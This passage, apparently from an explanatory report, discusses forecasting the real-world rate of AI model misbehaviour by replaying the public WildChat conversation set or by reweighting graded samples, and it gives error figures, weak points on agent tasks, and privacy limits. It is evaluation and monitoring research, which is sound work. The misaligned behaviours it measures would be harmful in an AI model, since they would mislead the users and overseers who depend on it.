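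### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, so OpenAI's researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for choosing between models.

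Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. Grading without the models' reasoning, as most outsiders would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

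WildChat failed on behaviours involving agents and tools, where errors were about 37 times larger than on other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Neither paper reports trying reweighting, though it looks like an obvious next step. Williams and colleagues mention a related idea for future work: oversampling conversations likely to cause rare failures, then correcting for the oversampling. If OpenAI published the shares of its traffic by topic, language and length, outsiders could weight WildChat to match. This might help with the greetings and the short conversations, but it would do little for agents, because WildChat has almost no agent conversations to upweight.

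### Choosing between replay and reweighting

If a company has its own logs, can run the model and can afford the grading, it should replay recent inputs. Replay preserves everything in the prompt, including features that nobody recorded, and unlike reweighting it works for a new model. If the model is already in use, the company can skip the replay and grade a random sample of the model's logged answers.

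Reweighting remains useful when the company can no longer run the model or already has a large set of expensive expert grades. It may also be better for agents if the company can't reproduce the tools they depended on. A company can also combine the two methods. For example, one about to launch in Brazil could replay its existing conversations and give more weight to the Portuguese ones, if it has enough of them.

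Privacy can rule out replay. Customers may forbid a company from reusing their conversations, and an outside evaluator may never see them. The company could still run the evaluator's code on its own systems and release only the totals. If it can't do that, it may be able to share category counts, which are enough to reweight old results or a public dataset. The evaluator would then rely on exchangeability again.
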